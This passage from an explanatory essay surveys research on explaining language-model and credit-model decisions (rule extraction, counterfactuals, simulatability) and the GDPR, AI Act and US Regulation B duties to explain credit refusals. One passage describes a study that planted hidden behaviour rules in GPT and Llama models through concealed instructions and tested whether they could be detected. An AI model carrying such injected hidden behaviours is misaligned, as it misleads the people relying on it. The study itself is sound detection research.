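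*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts to explain models that judge whether a text is harmful. For example, one judge flags a question about cutting the heads off fish. A second language model proposes concepts for and against the verdict, LIME identifies the words that influenced the verdict, and a check removes concepts that those words don't support. The result is a local rule: harmful *because* of cutting off heads, *despite* the culinary context. The "despite" part is useful to developers because it names a consideration that perhaps should have changed the verdict. A second algorithm, GloVE, merges similar concepts from many cases into a general set of rules.

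For Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model, GloVE's rules matched 71% to 98% of verdicts, depending on the dataset. GELPE, an earlier method with rules about words, matched 22% to 71%. For Meta's Llama Guard, however, GELPE matched more verdicts than GloVE on at least four of the seven datasets, and GloVE's fidelity fell to 57% on one of them. Some of the highest figures may mean little, because a rule that calls everything harmful does well on a dataset of mostly harmful requests. Gajcin and colleagues report only a marginal gain in users' understanding. One difficulty is that concepts are vague. Two readers may disagree about whether a text contains "distressing imagery", whereas anyone can check whether an income is below £45,000.

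*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tests whether rule extraction recovers the right rules. Sovrano planted 14 rules in GPT and Llama models through hidden instructions, in the style of "if a topic is controversial, oversimplify it". Each model rated topics from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, such as how controversial or technical they are. Sovrano also measured the length, readability and other properties of the model's explanations of those topics. This turned text into a table, to which ordinary methods apply.

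RuleFit, an established method that selects rules from decision trees, ranked the planted rule first 31.4% of the time. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's version, uses SHAP scores to steer the trees towards important features, which raised this to 57.1%. SHAP alone could identify the right features but not how they combined. Accuracy fell as the planted rules became more complex, and many real behaviours are more complex than these. A rule extracted from a language model is therefore best treated as a guess to test with edited prompts.

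### Asking the model for the smallest change

Counterfactuals would take much less work to find if the model could supply its own. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce one, and that when given the altered text, they often didn't make the prediction it was meant to produce.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether the changes models proposed were small. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from short descriptions with two to four features. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every one and find the smallest change to a description that altered the prediction. They then asked the model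 for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation.

| | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Change worked (income task, average of seven models) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Change was the smallest that works (all tasks and models) | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's working changes: average overshoot on income, house prices and heart disease | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

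The overshoot is the unnecessary part of the change, measured as a share of the largest possible distance between two descriptions. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Such counterfactuals are valid but almost useless as explanations. When asked for the smallest change, models usually proposed one too small to cross the decision boundary. This is worse, because an applicant who followed such advice would be refused again.

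The models probably failed because they didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never considered what it would predict. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test. Nor were the predictions too erratic, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes failed under every wording when the researchers reworded the income question 50 times.

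Results on ordinary text look better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested whether ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models could edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that their own answers would change. With a plain request, success on reviews ranged from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model to 94.0% for the largest Qwen model. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points, and larger models' edits fell more often on passages that people had marked as evidence.

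This is consistent with the earlier finding, because anyone can turn a bad review into a good one by replacing "dull" with "gripping", without knowing a particular model's threshold. The researchers could measure how close the edits were to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Asking the models to list the decisive words first usually made the edits smaller and more like human judgements. This can make an explanation more convincing even as it becomes less accurate, as with the largest Qwen model, whose success rate on reviews fell to 82.9%.

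### Predicting the model from its stated reasons

Most self-explanations are reasons in plain language, which cannot be tested directly by submitting them to the model. Researchers instead test whether an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*.

The broadest test is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the newest at the time. Each model answered questions about described cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The score is

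(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations contained real information. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

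Explanations help people predict a language model's answers much less than they help other language models do so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Language models given the same task gained about 15 to 30 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that these models can make their predictions without using the explanation.

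The form of the explanation also matters for language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature attributions put into words with models' own written reasons. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, step-by-step reasons help simulators substantially more than attributions do.

It is still unclear whether models have information about themselves that outsiders can't learn, but any advantage seems small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that a model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than one by a different model that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved, but neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did when trained on the same data about that behaviour. When models were trained to explain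 themselves in open-ended prose, their explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

### What carries over from tabular data

Counterfactuals are still easy to check with language models if people repeat each test enough times to account for varying answers. A model's own explanation can suggest which edits to try. As with other models, explanations tend to increase people's confidence more than their understanding, and fluent prose may well make this worse.

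Rudin's warning that a surrogate can match a model's outputs for different reasons also applies to language models. Researchers sometimes study an open language model in place of a closed one whose internals they can't see. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that agreement in predictions, or even in internal mechanisms, does not imply that the two models have similar attributions.

Guarantees mostly do not carry over to language models, because nobody can check every letter an applicant could write. Alex, the applicant in Baron's example, suspects racial discrimination. If Alex had written a letter, it might have revealed race through a name, a street or a turn of phrase. The bank could prove that one of these details affected the decision by editing it and getting a different decision. But if every edit the bank tried left the decision unchanged, that would not prove that race played no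 part.

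## What the law asks an explanation to contain

The European Union and the United States both give applicants who are refused credit a right to some explanation of the decision, but neither prescribes Shapley values, rules or counterfactuals. Lenders have to work out which form would satisfy each legal duty from its wording and purpose.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Its preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. Under Article 15, a person facing such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 generally also lets them give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

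The leading case on what this information must include is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. It didn't matter that the operator, rather than Dun & Bradstreet, had refused the contract, because the Court had held in SCHUFA (2023) that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

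Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. The company had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, her credit standing appeared very good from this information, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

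The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the company must explain its method even if the calculation is complicated.

The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it as one possibility for this kind of profiling and left the decision to the Viennese court.

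A single counterfactual might not meet the Court's standard, because the one about a guarantor doesn't tell our loan applicant that the model also used their income and credit record. Adding the counterfactual about those two features would fix this. So could a short rule, such as "Only people with a guarantor, or with a high income and a clean record, are approved." This rule is the complete algorithm, but it is not a complex formula.

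The words "actually applied" are a problem for surrogates. If the model tests for a guarantor, and the people with guarantors are exactly the home owners, a surrogate that tests for home ownership misstates the principle behind the decisions. Conditional Shapley values are also misleading in this case.

The Court concentrates on two of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, understanding a decision and contesting it. It reasons that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The judgment therefore gives applicants a strong claim to know what counted against them, but no clear claim to advice about recourse.

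The GDPR's wording may change. Amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right generally doesn't help an applicant if a loan officer makes the final decision with real discretion. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), people can ask for an explanation of a decision that someone based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

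The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover both the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". A rule or a list of the main factors seems to be the best way to give the main elements. None of the three forms covers the system's role, because they describe the model and not what the loan officer did with its output. The bank would have to add, for example, that the officer saw a risk score of 30% and that its policy is to refuse anyone above 25%.

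*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would require more than a list of factors. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it.

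It is also unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, postponing the main requirements for systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not change the text of Article 86 or postpone it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date is still August 2026, so formally the right already applies.

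But two other provisions may leave applicants with little to use. The EU's postponement covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until a court settles these points, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

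### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons and state them specifically. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, gives more detail in its official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

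- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one.
- There is no fixed number, but more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without adding that it was too short.
- If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy, the lender must name it.

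The last requirement calls for something like a rule, because the factor guarantees the refusal whatever else the application contains. For other refusals by a scoring system, under the commentary, the lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

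Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and reports two reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Credit record | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Years at address | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Compared with all applicants, this person falls short by 15 points on income, 10 on years at address and 5 on credit record, so the notice lists income and years at address. Compared with those who just passed, the person falls short by 8 points on income, 15 on years at address and 10 on credit record, so the notice lists years at address and credit record and omits income, which was the top reason under the first method.

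In a points system like this, each shortfall is the feature's marginal SHAP score with the sign reversed, and the two methods differ only in their reference distribution. This helps explain why lenders have met the duty with ranked attributions. A lender that replaces its points system with a neural network no longer has separate points for each factor, but it can rank the Shapley values and send the same kind of notice.

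The ranking is less reliable when features interact. In population B, a notice listing our loan applicant's top two factors by SHAP score would omit the guarantor. The guarantor still ranks third when only approved applicants are used as the reference, with a marginal score of about −0.28, compared with −0.36 each for income and record. Whether this notice leaves out a "principal" reason is debatable, and the commentary's methods don't settle it because they assume a separate score for each factor, so the safest course is to name all three factors.

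### Guidance on complex models

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders not to use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). In a second circular, it warned that lenders using AI often can't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023).

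The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) by NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, the CFPB withdrew them because its policy was now generally not to issue guidance, and it did not question their content. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026. That report needs confirmation from the regulator, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons either way.

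The regulation itself also supports the warning about checklists. Under one of its appendices, in the copy that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, a lender may not tick the closest reason on a form if that isn't the reason it used.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the provisions on disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. An applicant who learns that the lender scored their neighbourhood, and suspects that neighbourhood stands in for race, can therefore do less with that information under Regulation B than before.

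### Which form serves which purpose

The table compares what each form would tell an applicant with what the legal texts ask for.

| What the applicant should learn | Ranked attribution | One counterfactual | One rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the model used (GDPR) | most of them, if the lender sends the full list | only the features it changes | only the features in its conditions |
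| How different data would change the result (suggested under the GDPR) | no | yes, for one change | no |
| The principal factors (US) | yes, relative to a reference | may omit some | may omit some |
| The system's role in the procedure (AI Act) | no | no | no |

A notice can meet the American standard without telling the applicant what to change. In the experiment by John-Mathews, requesting a larger amount would have helped. A lender that gave "amount requested" as its reason would be naming a real factor, but most people would respond by asking for less. A counterfactual is much better for showing applicants what to change, and the commentary does not appear to prohibit lenders from adding one.

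Counterfactuals are weaker when someone suspects discrimination. A lender can give only true counterfactuals and never mention race, as in Baron's example of Alex. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions based on race except under strict conditions, but Alex can't easily invoke it without evidence that race played a part. The American ban on omitting a principal reason suits his case better, though it wouldn't cover a factor that made a small but decisive difference and ranked fifth. A rule can also omit race if its other conditions guarantee the refusal.

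Model owners can shape every form of explanation to hide what a model relies on. Barocas and colleagues' warning about the power to choose which features to highlight therefore applies to both American notices and European explanations. Someone other than the lender needs to be able to check the explanation against the model, and trade secrets are an obstacle to this.

### Trade secrets

Forms of explanation differ greatly in how much they reveal about the model. If a model uses twenty yes-or-no features, a counterfactual reveals the model's decision for two profiles, the applicant's own and the altered one. An exact rule with two conditions reveals the decision for all 262,144 profiles that meet both. A list of principal reasons reveals only that the model uses certain factors, so American lenders can usually comply without revealing much about their models.

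Complete lists reveal even more. If the lender gives the two sufficient reasons for our applicant's refusal and confirms that there are no others, a competitor can deduce the decision for five of the eight profiles. If an extra qualification never turns an approval into a refusal, the competitor can also deduce the other three and so copy the whole model. Real models are far harder to reconstruct, but a lender still has an understandable reason to prefer sending each applicant one counterfactual.

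In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides what the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit this. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted CK to have.

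This procedure allows different explanations for different readers. The authority could examine the complete rule or query the model, while the applicant receives a few counterfactuals and a full list of the features that counted. CK could not have discovered from her letter whether the company had given her data equal weight, but an authority with access to the model could have varied one item at a time and observed how her score changed.
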